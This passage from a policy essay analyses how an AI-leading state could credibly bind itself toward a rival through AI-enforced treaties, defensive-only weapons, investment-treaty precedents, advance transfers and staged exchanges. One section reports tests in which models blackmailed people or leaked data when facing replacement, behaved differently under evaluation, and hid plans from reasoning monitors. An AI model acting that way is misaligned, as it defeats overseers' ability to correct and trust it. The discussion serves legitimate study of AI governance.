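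The treaty's coverage and duration matter too. A government could give a forbidden task to a department whose agents the treaty does not cover. Treaties usually contain rules for withdrawal, and Maas and Olasunkanmi do not settle when the parties should be able to withdraw. If the leader may withdraw, even an agent that follows the treaty perfectly will stop applying it afterward, so the restriction would be no more permanent than an ordinary treaty.

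Legal skill is probably a smaller obstacle. Judges at the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, gave AI-written briefs average to superior marks without knowing who had written them, though they found the analysis weaker than the organisation. Models have improved a lot since then. It is harder to tell whether an agent's stated reasoning is its real reasoning. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the models described the correct method and then did not use it. Models trained to please their users might also read a treaty in favour of the government using them.

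### Weapons that fire only in defence

The leader could instead put the restriction into its weapons. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields*, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. His example in *Engines of Creation*, quoted in a mailing-list post, is a space-based system that shoots only at mass launches of missiles. Because it would not fire at anything else, its owner could not use it to attack or to blockade space. Drexler added that a system unable to tell the two sides apart would be better still.

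This addition is important because a shield that stops only the rival's missiles leaves the rival unable to retaliate, which makes it easier for the leader to attack. A neutral shield would stop the leader's missiles too, but neither shield would prevent a cyberattack.

Patell and Guest set demanding requirements for such weapons. Rivals would have to be sure that the weapons really were shields, that the leader could not remove the restriction, and that it was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. The shields would also have to make up so much of the arsenal that the remaining weapons posed no serious threat. Both sides would have reasons to fool the sensors. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, while the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would favour trigger conditions it secretly knew how to fake.

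Simple restrictions are easier to trust. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis of how AI systems could make binding promises to one another, argues that outsiders can predict how an automatic mechanism will respond if its workings are simple enough. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. The missile would only have to detect its own location, whereas a rule against striking first requires a judgment about who started the war.

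But a missile that cannot enter the rival's airspace cannot retaliate against it. A leader that restricted all its nuclear missiles this way would give up its deterrent, and if it restricted only some, the rival would still have to worry about the rest. Such a boundary, called a geofence, may therefore suit new AI-designed weapons better than existing nuclear forces.

The nearest precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shows that a state can build reliable locks into its most important weapons. But Patell and Guest note that these locks constrain individuals and leave the military as a whole free to fire. A state that built active shields would have to lock itself out, which is a much greater sacrifice.

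### Getting around the restriction

All the AI-based guarantees depend on developers being able to control what an AI system will do, which they cannot yet do reliably. The research that Maas and Olasunkanmi survey gives little reason to think that trained values carry over dependably to new situations. In tests, leading models blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information when the models faced replacement or the company's plans changed, often against direct instructions. Some models behaved differently when they recognised that they were being evaluated. When developers penalised models for planning misbehaviour in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide their plans.

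Researchers often design such tests to provoke failures, so the results do not show how often a model would break a treaty in ordinary use. But a government that wanted to break its promise would also try to provoke failures, and could keep trying until it succeeded. It could also retrain the model. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply remove trained refusals. Developers would have to stop the model's owner from misusing it, rather than outsiders as they normally do.

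Removing the dangerous capabilities might be safer than training a model to refuse, because a model that cannot design a new weapon will not do so for anyone. But such abilities may emerge from general progress, so developers would have to find and suppress them in each new system. Locks built into the chips might help enforce the limits, but engineers have not finished developing them.

If the leader overcame these technical problems, it would still have to prove to outsiders that the AI systems they know about obey the restriction and that there are no others. To verify the first claim, inspectors would need to know that nobody had retrained the systems since the last check. To verify the second, they might have to track computing power throughout the leader's territory. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that opening a system to inspection may not produce trust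 when one side is much more capable than the other. It adds that a system could change something in the outside world before becoming transparent. A leader could similarly move a forbidden project before inviting inspectors in.

The leader could also get around the restriction through inventions. An AI system that refuses to plan an attack may still help invent a better battery or a cheaper rocket, which the leader could use in weapons without further help from AI. To prevent this, the restriction would have to cover any research with a possible military use. That would rule out much useful science and reduce the gains the leader promised to share.

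The restriction also has to survive the arrival of new models. A system that refuses to attack could still help to build one that does not refuse. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help to build the next only if the next had the same restriction, including this rule. If each generation passes on the restriction with probability *s*, and failures are independent and permanent, the chance that it is still in place after *n* generations is

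$$s^n$$

If the restriction has a 95% chance of surviving each new generation of AI, it has a 36% chance of surviving twenty generations. Raising that to 90% would require a success rate of about 99.5% per generation. The leader might also use human engineers and older AI systems to build an unrestricted successor, so binding only its newest models would not be enough.

For now, no AI-based guarantee meets the conditions for a lasting commitment. Even if a model follows a specification or a treaty, the leader can retrain it or build an unrestricted one. A rule about where a weapon may go is more robust because it does not depend on an AI's values, but it covers only that weapon.

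### Institutions that never expire

Better technology could change this assessment. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could preserve a set of values or rules indefinitely. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant government might preserve its constitution this way.

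The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. The government would then design all its military and police AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building forces that do not obey it. Keeping copies of the original AGI in several places would protect it against destruction. As the AI systems in daily use learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

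According to Forethought, two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if they could verify that all military and police AI on both sides was loyal to it. Forethought considers this possible in principle, given enough progress in reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. Some such treaties would probably benefit both countries by avoiding the waste of economic conflict or war.

This would directly address the type-shift problem, since the AI guardian's goal would stay fixed whoever was in office. The argument is more convincing about how long such an arrangement could last than about how a rival could get the leader to accept it. By the time AI can run an army and a police force, the leader may already be dominant and have no need to bind itself. The idea suits two powers that are roughly equal when the technology arrives and can bind each other at the same time.

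The main objection is that the same technology could preserve terrible rules. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A future dictator might design citizens who would never rebel, and so not even need to watch them. In a milder case, people who could choose the next generation's values might pass on their own moral mistakes. Patell and Guest worry that their own proposal for permanently protecting state sovereignty could be used to protect a malicious principle too. They also warn that rivals could use such methods to coerce the United States into accepting unreasonable demands.

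A time limit would reduce these dangers. Forethought notes that AGI-enforced treaties need not last forever, and a temporary one might satisfy a rival that expects to catch up. But if the rival hasn't caught up when the treaty expires, it will be at the leader's mercy.

### The price of a mistake

An irreversible step is also dangerous for a leader that has misjudged the situation. The rival may turn out to be aggressive and use the years of restraint to arm itself. The terms may suit the technology badly, for example if a ban on certain biological research keeps the leader from developing a vaccine. Or the leader's own AI may have a hidden fault. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers think people must be able to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and a restriction that every later generation preserves would suppress that ability by design.

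The earlier numbers give a rough idea of the risk a leader could accept. Suppose an irreversible step makes the leader 20 better off by avoiding a war, but 100 worse off if it has misjudged its rival or its AI. The step is worth taking only if the chance of a mistake is below one in six. If an escape clause cut the loss from 100 to 20, the leader could accept a chance of up to one half. But the rival would see the clause as another way for the leader to break its promise, and in the earlier example the rival would accept only a one in five chance of that, even to avoid war.

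The leader and the rival could agree that they may undo the step only together. This would let them repair a fault that threatened both, such as a dangerous flaw in the AI that enforces the treaty. If the fault hurt only the leader, the rival could demand large concessions in return for its consent. A dominant leader might also threaten the rival into consenting, so the arrangement would protect the rival only if it could still safely refuse.

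## What happened to foreign investors once host governments no longer needed them?

A rival that closes its AI programme in return for a promise is in much the same position as a company that builds a mine abroad. The company spends its money first and hopes to earn it back over decades, on land that another government controls. Once the mine is running, that government has less reason to honour the terms that attracted the company.

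The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern, the *obsolescing bargain*, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). At first the company has more bargaining power because it can take its capital and expertise elsewhere, so the host government offers low taxes and few conditions. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that power then shifts to the host, because the company can't easily withdraw the assets it has invested and the host can use them as leverage.

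A government can impose tougher terms on investors without seizing their assets. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, as Thomas and Worrall (1990) note in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. Soaring oil prices partly explain the rise, but the case shows that even a rich democracy with reliable courts may rewrite its terms when it has more to gain.

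Outright seizures were less common than Vernon's argument might suggest. Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their property. These firms made up 4.4% of the value of foreign-owned firms in those countries, according to figures cited by Thomas and Worrall. Some of the largest waves of seizures followed a change of regime, as in Cuba in 1959–60 and Chile in 1971–72. These cases are examples of the type-shift problem.

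### Spain's solar subsidies

In 2007 the Spanish government issued a decree that promised subsidies and guaranteed electricity prices to investors in renewable energy, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Investors funded and built the plants. Then the financial crisis strained the budget, and a new government dismantled the scheme between 2012 and 2014. By then the solar panels were already installed, and the investors could not move the business elsewhere.

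More than 50 arbitration cases followed. The Spanish government said that investors had claimed €10.6 billion, and that it had defeated claims worth €7.6 billion and lost claims worth €1.5 billion, with the rest undecided (*Belgian court backs seizure of Spanish assets in renewables saga*, Bloomberg, in Air Freight News). In June 2026, Staunton wrote in European Business Magazine that Spain still owed 27 investors about €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs.

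### The rival as investor

In an AI deal, the rival would be the investor and the dominant leader would be the host. The rival pays by closing its programme, and the promised share of AI income is its return. (If the leader builds data centres abroad, the roles are reversed.)

A rival that closes its AI programme is in most ways worse placed than a foreign investor. A government that seizes a mine may still need the company's engineers to run it, whereas the leader can benefit from the closure without the rival's help. A large company can also spread its risk over many countries, while a rival has only one AI programme and may be staking its survival on the deal. The rival's one advantage over the mine owner is that it can restart what it closed, though this gets harder each year as its researchers leave and the leader's systems improve.

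### Deals that a host keeps without a court

Thomas and Worrall, who published the final version of their article in 1994, asked what deal a host would honour if no court could force it to. In their model, each year has three steps:

1. The investor decides how much to invest.
2. The project produces output, which depends on the investment and on luck.
3. The host either takes its agreed payment or seizes the whole output.

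If the host seizes the output, the investor never returns, and the host cannot run the project alone. Leaving aside its attitude to risk, it therefore keeps its word as long as

$$t + aV \ge r$$

where *r* is this year's output, *t* is the host's agreed payment, *V* is what the deal will be worth to the host next year, and *a* is the weight it gives to money a year away. The host compares what it can grab today with everything it would get by waiting.

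Suppose the host counts next year's money at 90% of this year's, and the full-sized project costs 80 a year and produces 100. Without luck, the following schedule (with invented numbers) would hold:

| Year | Output, which the host could seize | Payment to the host | Value to the host of keeping the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 and every later year | 100 | 10 | 100 |

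From year three, payments of 10 a year forever are worth 100 to the host, just enough to stop it from seizing the output. In year one, those payments are two years away and worth only 81, so the investor must keep the project smaller. The investor could build at full size immediately and pay 10 a year from the start, but waiting saves it two payments of 10 and costs it less than 6 in lost profit.

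This is why investment starts low and the host's share rises over time. The investor's expected return falls, as Vernon observed, but here the worsening terms are part of the agreement from the start. The host keeps to the agreement early on because its largest gains come later.

The deal collapses if both sides know when it will end. In the last year the host has no future payments to lose, so it seizes everything. The investor foresees this and stays away that year, which makes the previous year the last one. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, back to the start.

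For an AI leader, dominance could be such a last year, because the leader may need nothing more from its rival afterwards. It helps that nobody knows the date, but even an uncertain ending weakens the deal. If there is a one in five chance each year that the deal ends before the next investment, the host values next year's money at only 72% of this year's. It would then have to receive at least 28 of every 100 produced to stay honest. That would leave the investor at most 72, less than the 80 it spends to produce the 100. An agreement that works while dominance is remote can therefore fail as dominance approaches, before anyone has broken it.

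### How investors stayed useful

Some companies kept their bargaining power by making sure the host still needed them. They used technology that was hard to operate without outside help, put different parts of a business in different countries, or kept bringing in new inventions. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies built plants in stages, even where this was bad engineering, so they would have something new to offer when the host pressed for better terms. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages. An executive said the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there".

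Statistical evidence also supports this. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, studied what share of their local businesses foreign companies were able to own. That share appeared to depend on the company's level of technology, how much the local business exported to other parts of the company, and competition from other multinationals. The size of the investment did not seem to matter much. A mine owner's exports give it power because the host cannot easily find other buyers. These findings are correlations, though, and some of the relationships were not simple.

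If size mattered little for these companies, a rival should not expect gratitude for a large sacrifice. It would do better to keep supplying something the leader wants, such as minerals, factory capacity or customers. Suppose that, under the earlier offer of a fifth, the leader owes the rival 20 every year and values next year's money at 90% of this year's. If the leader stops paying, it saves 20 every year starting now, but loses what the rival supplies starting next year. It will keep paying only if what the rival supplies is worth a little over 22 a year to it.

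Few supplies would pass that test indefinitely. Foreign companies could renew their technology because they were ahead of the host, but the rival would be behind the AI leader. The leader's AI could find substitutes for the rival's minerals or design factories to replace the rival's.

Staging is more promising. The rival could close one part of its programme after each payment and keep the ability to restart until late in the process. The leader would then lose something by cheating early. But the leader would also have to put up with a partial race for longer, and the rival would still have nothing to withhold after the last stage unless the leader needed something else from it.

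### From aid cuts to treaties

Investors' home countries also tried punishing hosts. After Brazil nationalised a telephone company in 1962, the American Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to any government that took American property and failed to meet its obligations within six months. Thomas and Worrall report that the United States invoked it only once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of several American companies. Because the United States had suspended the aid all at once, it had none left to withhold as a deterrent, and Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities.

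Investment treaties try to replace such pressure with law. The host promises foreign investors fair treatment and compensation if it takes their property, and agrees that they can bring claims before arbitrators instead of its own courts. If a dispute arises, it usually goes through these stages:

1. The investor files a claim, often at ICSID, an arbitration centre that belongs to the World Bank Group.
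2. The arbitrators decide whether the state broke the treaty and how much it owes.
3. If the state refuses to pay, the investor asks courts in other countries to recognise the award.
4. The investor looks for the state's property in those countries and asks the courts to seize it.

A treaty limits what a future government can do, so it is not obvious why hosts sign. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, suggest that a few poor countries can start a rush in which all hosts sign and end up worse off. An AI leader would not face this pressure if no one else were competing for the rival's cooperation.

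Treaties do not seem to have reassured investors much. In *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?*, Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki (2021) combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and found that treaties had an effect on foreign investment "so small as to be considered zero". They also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results. The small effect is disappointing, given that governments have negotiated more than 3,000 bilateral treaties, but Brada and colleagues say there may be a real effect that current methods are too weak to detect.

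A rival would care more about whether investor protections restrain governments than whether they attract investment, and the evidence on restraint is no more encouraging. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a Bank of Canada study, examined seizures from 1990 to 2014. Where people considered the government highly corrupt, stronger protection for investors was associated with more expropriation. Elsewhere there was no such link. The study attributes this to illicit deals between corrupt officials and investors, which may have little bearing on AI. Even so, it gives no reason to think that a treaty alone would restrain an AI leader.

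### Winning and collecting

Spain's creditors have done very well in court. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that states which have joined the ICSID convention cannot use sovereign immunity, the rule that shields states from foreign courts, to stop courts from recognizing an award. Mondaq's *UK Supreme Court confirms sovereign immunity is no defence* points out that the ruling does not remove the separate protection for a state's property. On 29 June the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal. By October, American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026).

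Collecting the money is much slower, because creditors have to fight over each asset. Morcillo (2026) reported in *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar* that in August 2026 they had a list of 400 Spanish assets they might seize. In April, a court in The Hague let one creditor seize the Dutch headquarters of the Cervantes Institute, Spain's cultural organisation. Others tried to intercept money that companies such as Adidas owed to Spanish sports bodies during the football World Cup.

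Spain did settle one award, of €32 million including interest, in June 2025, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). The money came from air-traffic fees that Eurocontrol, a European agency, owed to Spain and that a Belgian court had let the creditor seize. The €32 million is about 1.4% of the €2.3 billion that Staunton counts as unpaid. The European Commission sides with Spain, arguing that paying the awards would be illegal state aid.

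The largest case concerns Yukos, once Russia's biggest private oil producer, which the authorities broke up in the mid-2000s. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay three former shareholders $50 billion, according to *British court allows Yukos shareholders to pursue Russian assets* (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the country could in effect ignore such decisions. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final challenge in October 2025, and in March 2026 an English judge entered judgment for the shareholders. With interest, the debt had grown to about $66 billion, according to *Court dismisses public policy defence to enforcement* (Hill Dickinson).

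More than twelve years after the award, the former Yukos shareholders are still looking for property to seize. They are asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at Euroclear, a securities depository, as Prime reported in *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). Russia has appealed in England, where the court made it put up nearly £1 million in security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost.

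Awards can far exceed the property available to pay them, as in Finland. Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) describes claims there of more than €25 billion against Russia and its gas company Gazprom. One claimant, the Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz, is seeking €4.9 billion, but it and its subsidiaries have frozen Russian property worth a little over €35 million, less than 1% of that sum.

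### Courts and assets beyond the leader's reach

An arbitration award deters a state only as far as the state has property that creditors can seize. If the rival's fifth of AI income came to $500 billion a year and the leader had $100 billion of seizable property abroad, the leader could lose all of that property and still gain by not paying. It could also bring the property home before breaking its promise. Spain's creditors collected from Eurocontrol because Spain needs other countries to handle its air-traffic fees. A self-sufficient leader might have no such payments for creditors to intercept.

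The leader may be able to pressure foreign courts too. In July 2026 a court in Kazakhstan reversed its own ruling that had allowed Naftogaz to collect $1.4 billion from Gazprom, according to The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Court Overturns $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom* (2026). Whatever the court's reasons, Naftogaz was relying on a country that borders Russia to enforce a debt against a Russian company. When the US Supreme Court made it harder in 2025 to sue foreign states over seized property, it did so partly because it was concerned that other countries might let people sue the United States in return, as the law firm AGG explains in *Sovereign Immunity in Flux*. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could threaten other countries with far worse than lawsuits.

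Withdrawal from a treaty is a smaller danger, at least legally. Spain has left the Energy Charter Treaty, under which investors brought the renewable-energy cases, but Silván and Manzanedo (2025) note in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* that its exit does not affect pending cases or existing awards. The treaty also protects existing investments for twenty years after a member leaves. An AI treaty could copy this clause, so that a new government could not cancel the rival's claim by withdrawing. But a dominant leader could ignore the clause as easily as the original promise.

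A treaty of this kind could still be useful for smaller promises that fall due early, while the leader trades and owns property abroad. A rival might recover a few billion dollars in missed payments, but the Spanish cases suggest that it could wait ten years for the money, and AI could change the balance of power sooner than that.

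## Can the leader share in advance instead of promising?

A rival might ask the leader to pay before it becomes dominant, because courts can do little to enforce a promise against a leader too strong for them. Such a payment differs from a costly signal. Suppose the leader either spends a billion dollars on safeguards or sends a billion dollars to the rival. Either way, it loses the same amount and gives the same slight evidence of its intentions, since an aggressive leader would also pay to avoid a war. But if the rival receives the money, it no longer needs to know what the leader intends, only whether it can keep the money.

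### The price of paying early

Suppose AI will bring a dominant leader gains of 1,000, and the leader promises the rival a fifth of them. If the rival sees a 10% chance that the leader will honour the promise, the promised 200 is worth 20 to it, so 20 delivered now is worth just as much. If the rival has only an even chance of keeping what it receives, because the leader may later seize or disable it, the leader has to deliver 40. Leaving aside interest and attitudes to risk, the payment that matches a promise is

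$$x = \frac{hS}{k}$$

where *S* is the promised sum, *h* is the chance that the leader honours the promise, and *k* is the chance that the rival keeps an early payment.

The rival values a payment of 20 now as much as the promise, but neither is enough to end the race. If we multiply the figures in the earlier example of a race by ten, the rival can expect 100 from racing, so it would refuse any deal worth 20. The leader could add a payment of 80 now to its promise, or drop the promise and pay 100 now. The rival values both offers equally, but an honest leader should prefer the second, because the first will eventually cost it 280, including the 200 it promised. If the rival had only an even chance of keeping the money, the leader would have to pay 200 now, but it would still gain, because a race would cost it 400.

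Fear of domination quickly increases how much the rival demands. If the rival counts domination as a loss of 1,000, it wants another 100 for every ten percentage points the deal adds to the risk of domination. At some point the leader gives up less by reducing that risk than by compensating the rival for it.

But the leader doesn't have the 1,000 in gains yet, and it can't use what it gives away to stay ahead. If the gains never come, it will have given that away for nothing.

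The reply is that sharing early gains costs the leader little. Suppose the leader earns 10 from AI in the first year and its income doubles each year. Over four years it earns 150. If it hands over a fifth as the money comes in, the rival receives 30, which is worth more to the rival than the distrusted promise of 200, and the leader keeps four-fifths of its income. To deliver the full 100 in those years, though, the leader would have to give up two-thirds of its income. It could instead borrow, or hand over assets whose price already reflects the expected gains, such as company shares.

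An early promise that is easy to make is less useful than sharing in advance. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal under which AI companies would commit, before they had large profits, to donating part of any profits above a very high threshold. A company may find it easy to sign while such profits are remote, but the rival still has to wait for its money. In 2019 OpenAI adopted a related arrangement, in which returns to investors above a cap would go to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI planned to abandon this model to attract investors, roughly as a sceptical rival would have predicted.

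### What the rival can keep

The value of *k* depends on what the leader hands over.

| Transfer | What the rival can do without the leader | How the transfer can lose its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Buy whatever sellers will supply | The leader freezes deposits it can reach, or grows so rich that the sum no longer matters |
| AI chips | Train and run its own models | Newer chips outclass them, or the rival lacks power, software or repairs |
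| Model weights | Run and adapt the model on its own chips | The leader builds a much better model |
| Know-how | Build its own systems and improve them | The leader discovers better methods, or hires away the people who know the old ones |
| Defensive technology | Protect itself against known attacks | The leader invents a new kind of attack |
| Access through the leader's servers | Nothing, except use what it has already learned | The leader switches it off |

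Some of these are of little use alone. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country may gain little from a large supply of chips if it lacks the engineers to use them. Engineers can also leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, according to figures Dennis and colleagues cite. China has plenty of engineers and would probably gain more from chips, whereas a smaller rival might need all of them together.

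Transfers for consumption, such as medicines or cash that a government spends on pensions, improve people's lives but don't make the rival safer, because they don't stop the leader from becoming dominant. A dominant leader couldn't undo the benefits people had already received, but it could take back whatever was left. It might also outgrow the gift, just as it can outgrow a penalty.

A rival with strong cyber-defences and its own advanced AI is harder to rob, so it is more likely to keep that capability and everything else it received. In the earlier game of war and restraint, an aggressive leader held back only if the penalty for domination was at least as large as the gain. Unlike other devices, which raise the penalty, a transfer of capability lowers the gain. If better defences cut the gain from 100 to 30, a penalty of 30 is enough.

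The leader could also share benefits that nobody can take back and that barely change the balance of power. One example is disease eradication, which Patell and Guest mention as a use of American AI that would also benefit adversaries. But the rival would benefit whether or not it had closed its AI programme, so the leader could not easily demand anything in return. The same is true of any model or product that would reach the rival through the market anyway.

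### Chips and model access in 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied by disabling both models for all its customers. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

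About 200 organisations had an earlier preview of Mythos, and a few of them, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept their access. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (Reuters, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

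The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and the government had a security reason for it. Still, it clearly showed how little a rival can rely on access that someone else can switch off. A government that was not yet dominant cut off an agency of its own allies within days of a model's release, and the company that had sold the access could not prevent it.

By contrast, anyone who has downloaded a model's published weights can keep running them, whatever the US or Chinese government decides. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and OpenAI released those of its gpt-oss models that August. Neither company asked for anything in return, though, and these models have since fallen well behind the best.

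Sharing chips is partly reversible. In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring export licences for AI chips bound for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and for approved companies there. The approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 and subsidiaries of American companies such as Amazon (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The United States can restore the licence requirement for future shipments, but it can't easily recover chips it has already delivered.

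If *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company iFynx, is right, Qatar may import up to 300,000 AI chips through 2028. The Qatari company Qai would get 100,000, and 200,000 would go to data centres run by American companies. A Qatari company would therefore control at most a third of the chips, and the United States could halt deliveries at any point.

Both arrangements are permissions to buy, so neither gives away any of the leader's gains, and both favour partners. Freifeld notes that the Commerce Department justified the new rule partly by the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran. The UAE helped first and was rewarded afterwards, and a rival would be reluctant to accept that order. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the UAE's main AI company also plans to become an American one. That would give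 Washington more legal power over the company's chips, including those already delivered.

### The Marshall Plan

The best-known case of a dominant state sharing its wealth is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. Between 1948 and 1952 it provided about $13.3 billion, mostly as grants. The total was roughly 5% of American GDP in 1948, or a little over 1% a year. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded this target in 2023.

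Much of the aid arrived as food, fuel and machinery. The United States couldn't take back food that people had eaten, and the machines stayed in European factories. Future deliveries were much less secure, because Congress voted the money a year at a time. In December 1948, after Dutch troops attacked the Indonesian republic, the United States suspended aid for the Dutch East Indies. The threat of losing aid for the Netherlands as well probably helped persuade the Dutch government to negotiate.

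The Marshall Plan is good evidence that a dominant state may share when it sees an advantage, since the United States wanted prosperous allies and customers. But it gives little reason to expect a rival to accept such an offer. The Soviet Union joined the first talks in Paris in 1947 but walked out, and it made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away. Soviet leaders feared that American money would bring American influence over eastern Europe. An AI leader's rival might turn down even a generous transfer if it came with advisers, audits and dependence on foreign suppliers.

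The recipients did not have to give up a weapons programme in return, either. Britain, which received the most aid, was developing an atomic bomb throughout. The aid was also small compared with what an AI deal might require, since a fifth of a leader's gains from AI could be many times 1% of its economy.

### The danger of sharing capability

The transfers that best protect the rival are also the ones most likely to cause harm. Dennis and colleagues worry that wider access to advanced AI could help governments spy on their citizens, or help states and terrorists build biological weapons. They add that once a capability has spread widely, it may be practically impossible to restrict or recall it when a danger comes to light. More developers near the frontier could also mean more pressure to skip safety tests.

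A promise of peaceful use may not contain these dangers. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but in 1974 it exploded its first nuclear device, made with plutonium from that reactor, and called the explosion peaceful. By then the suppliers could cut off further help but could not take back what India had learned.

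The leader could attach technical controls to what it shares. Dennis and colleagues discuss two kinds. Cloud providers could classify how customers use their computing power, to check that nobody is training a dangerous model, and future chips might have limits built into them. But a control that lets the leader stop misuse may also let it stop legitimate use, so the rival would again depend on something the leader can switch off. Control by a third party might help, provided the leader could not coerce that party.

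Sharing capability in advance can also make the rival harder to satisfy. Suppose the leader delivers chips worth 100, and they raise what the rival can expect from racing from 100 to 150. The rival already has the chips, so the leader has to offer another 150 in something else to persuade it not to race. A state that hopes for such offers may even speed up its AI programme so that it is offered more to stop.

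Defensive technology looks like the best compromise, especially vaccines, systems that detect new diseases, and software that finds and repairs security flaws. These make the rival safer without giving it much it could use in an attack. There are exceptions, such as the one-sided missile shields discussed earlier. AI that finds security flaws for repair can also help an attacker find them.

### Exchange in small steps

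Paying in advance creates a commitment problem for the rival, which could take the payment and keep racing. The two sides can reduce this risk by dividing the exchange into small parts. Suppose the rival has ten AI laboratories, each worth 10 to it in the race, and the leader offers 12 for closing each one. The leader pays the first 12, the rival closes one laboratory, inspectors confirm the closure, and the leader pays the next 12. If either side stops the exchange, the other stops too.

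The leader should go first in each round because it can better withstand being cheated. If the rival takes a payment and closes nothing, the leader loses 12 instead of 120. If the leader stops paying, the rival has already received the agreed price for every laboratory it has closed and still has the rest.

As with foreign investors and their hosts, a known final round can unravel the whole agreement. Here, the rival would gain 10 by taking the tenth payment and keeping its last laboratory. A penalty of a little over 10, such as a modest loss of trade, is enough to prevent this. If everything were exchanged at once, the rival would gain 100 by cheating, so the penalty would have to be ten times larger. Small steps therefore make ordinary penalties useful again, as long as they would still hurt either side.

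North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States worked partly this way. North Korea froze its plutonium programme and received 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year while an international consortium began building it two power reactors. The crucial nuclear parts would arrive only after inspectors had accounted for the country's past nuclear activities. North Korea would finish dismantling its old facilities only when the new reactors were complete. The freeze lasted about eight years. In late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the oil shipments stopped. Within months, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its old reactor. Because the exchange was gradual, neither side had given up anything decisive, but it ended before the crucial parts were delivered or the old facilities were dismantled.

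An AI deal could fail at the same point, with worse consequences. Suppose the rival can still catch up as long as one of its ten laboratories is open, and closing the last one assures the leader of dominance. Once it closes, the leader can stop all further payments, take back earlier ones and dominate the rival. A payment of 12 can't compensate the rival for that, and a penalty designed for small breaches won't deter the leader. Closing the last laboratory in ten smaller stages doesn't help, because the rival still loses its ability to catch up at one of them.

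A breakthrough by the leader could also make an early step decisive without warning. If there is a 5% chance of this in each round, the chance that it happens within ten rounds is about 40%. Shorter rounds would reduce the risk, but inspectors need time to confirm each closure, and a leader that expects a breakthrough soon has a reason to delay.

The order of delivery can limit the damage. Before any step that might be decisive, the rival should have the things it can keep and use alone, above all its defences. Model access and yearly payments can come later, since the rival could survive losing them. If the rival cannot get enough protection this way, it should refuse to close the last laboratory. The leader would then have to decide whether to share the benefits with a rival that has stopped racing but could start again.

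## Could assets held by a third party make a breach too expensive?

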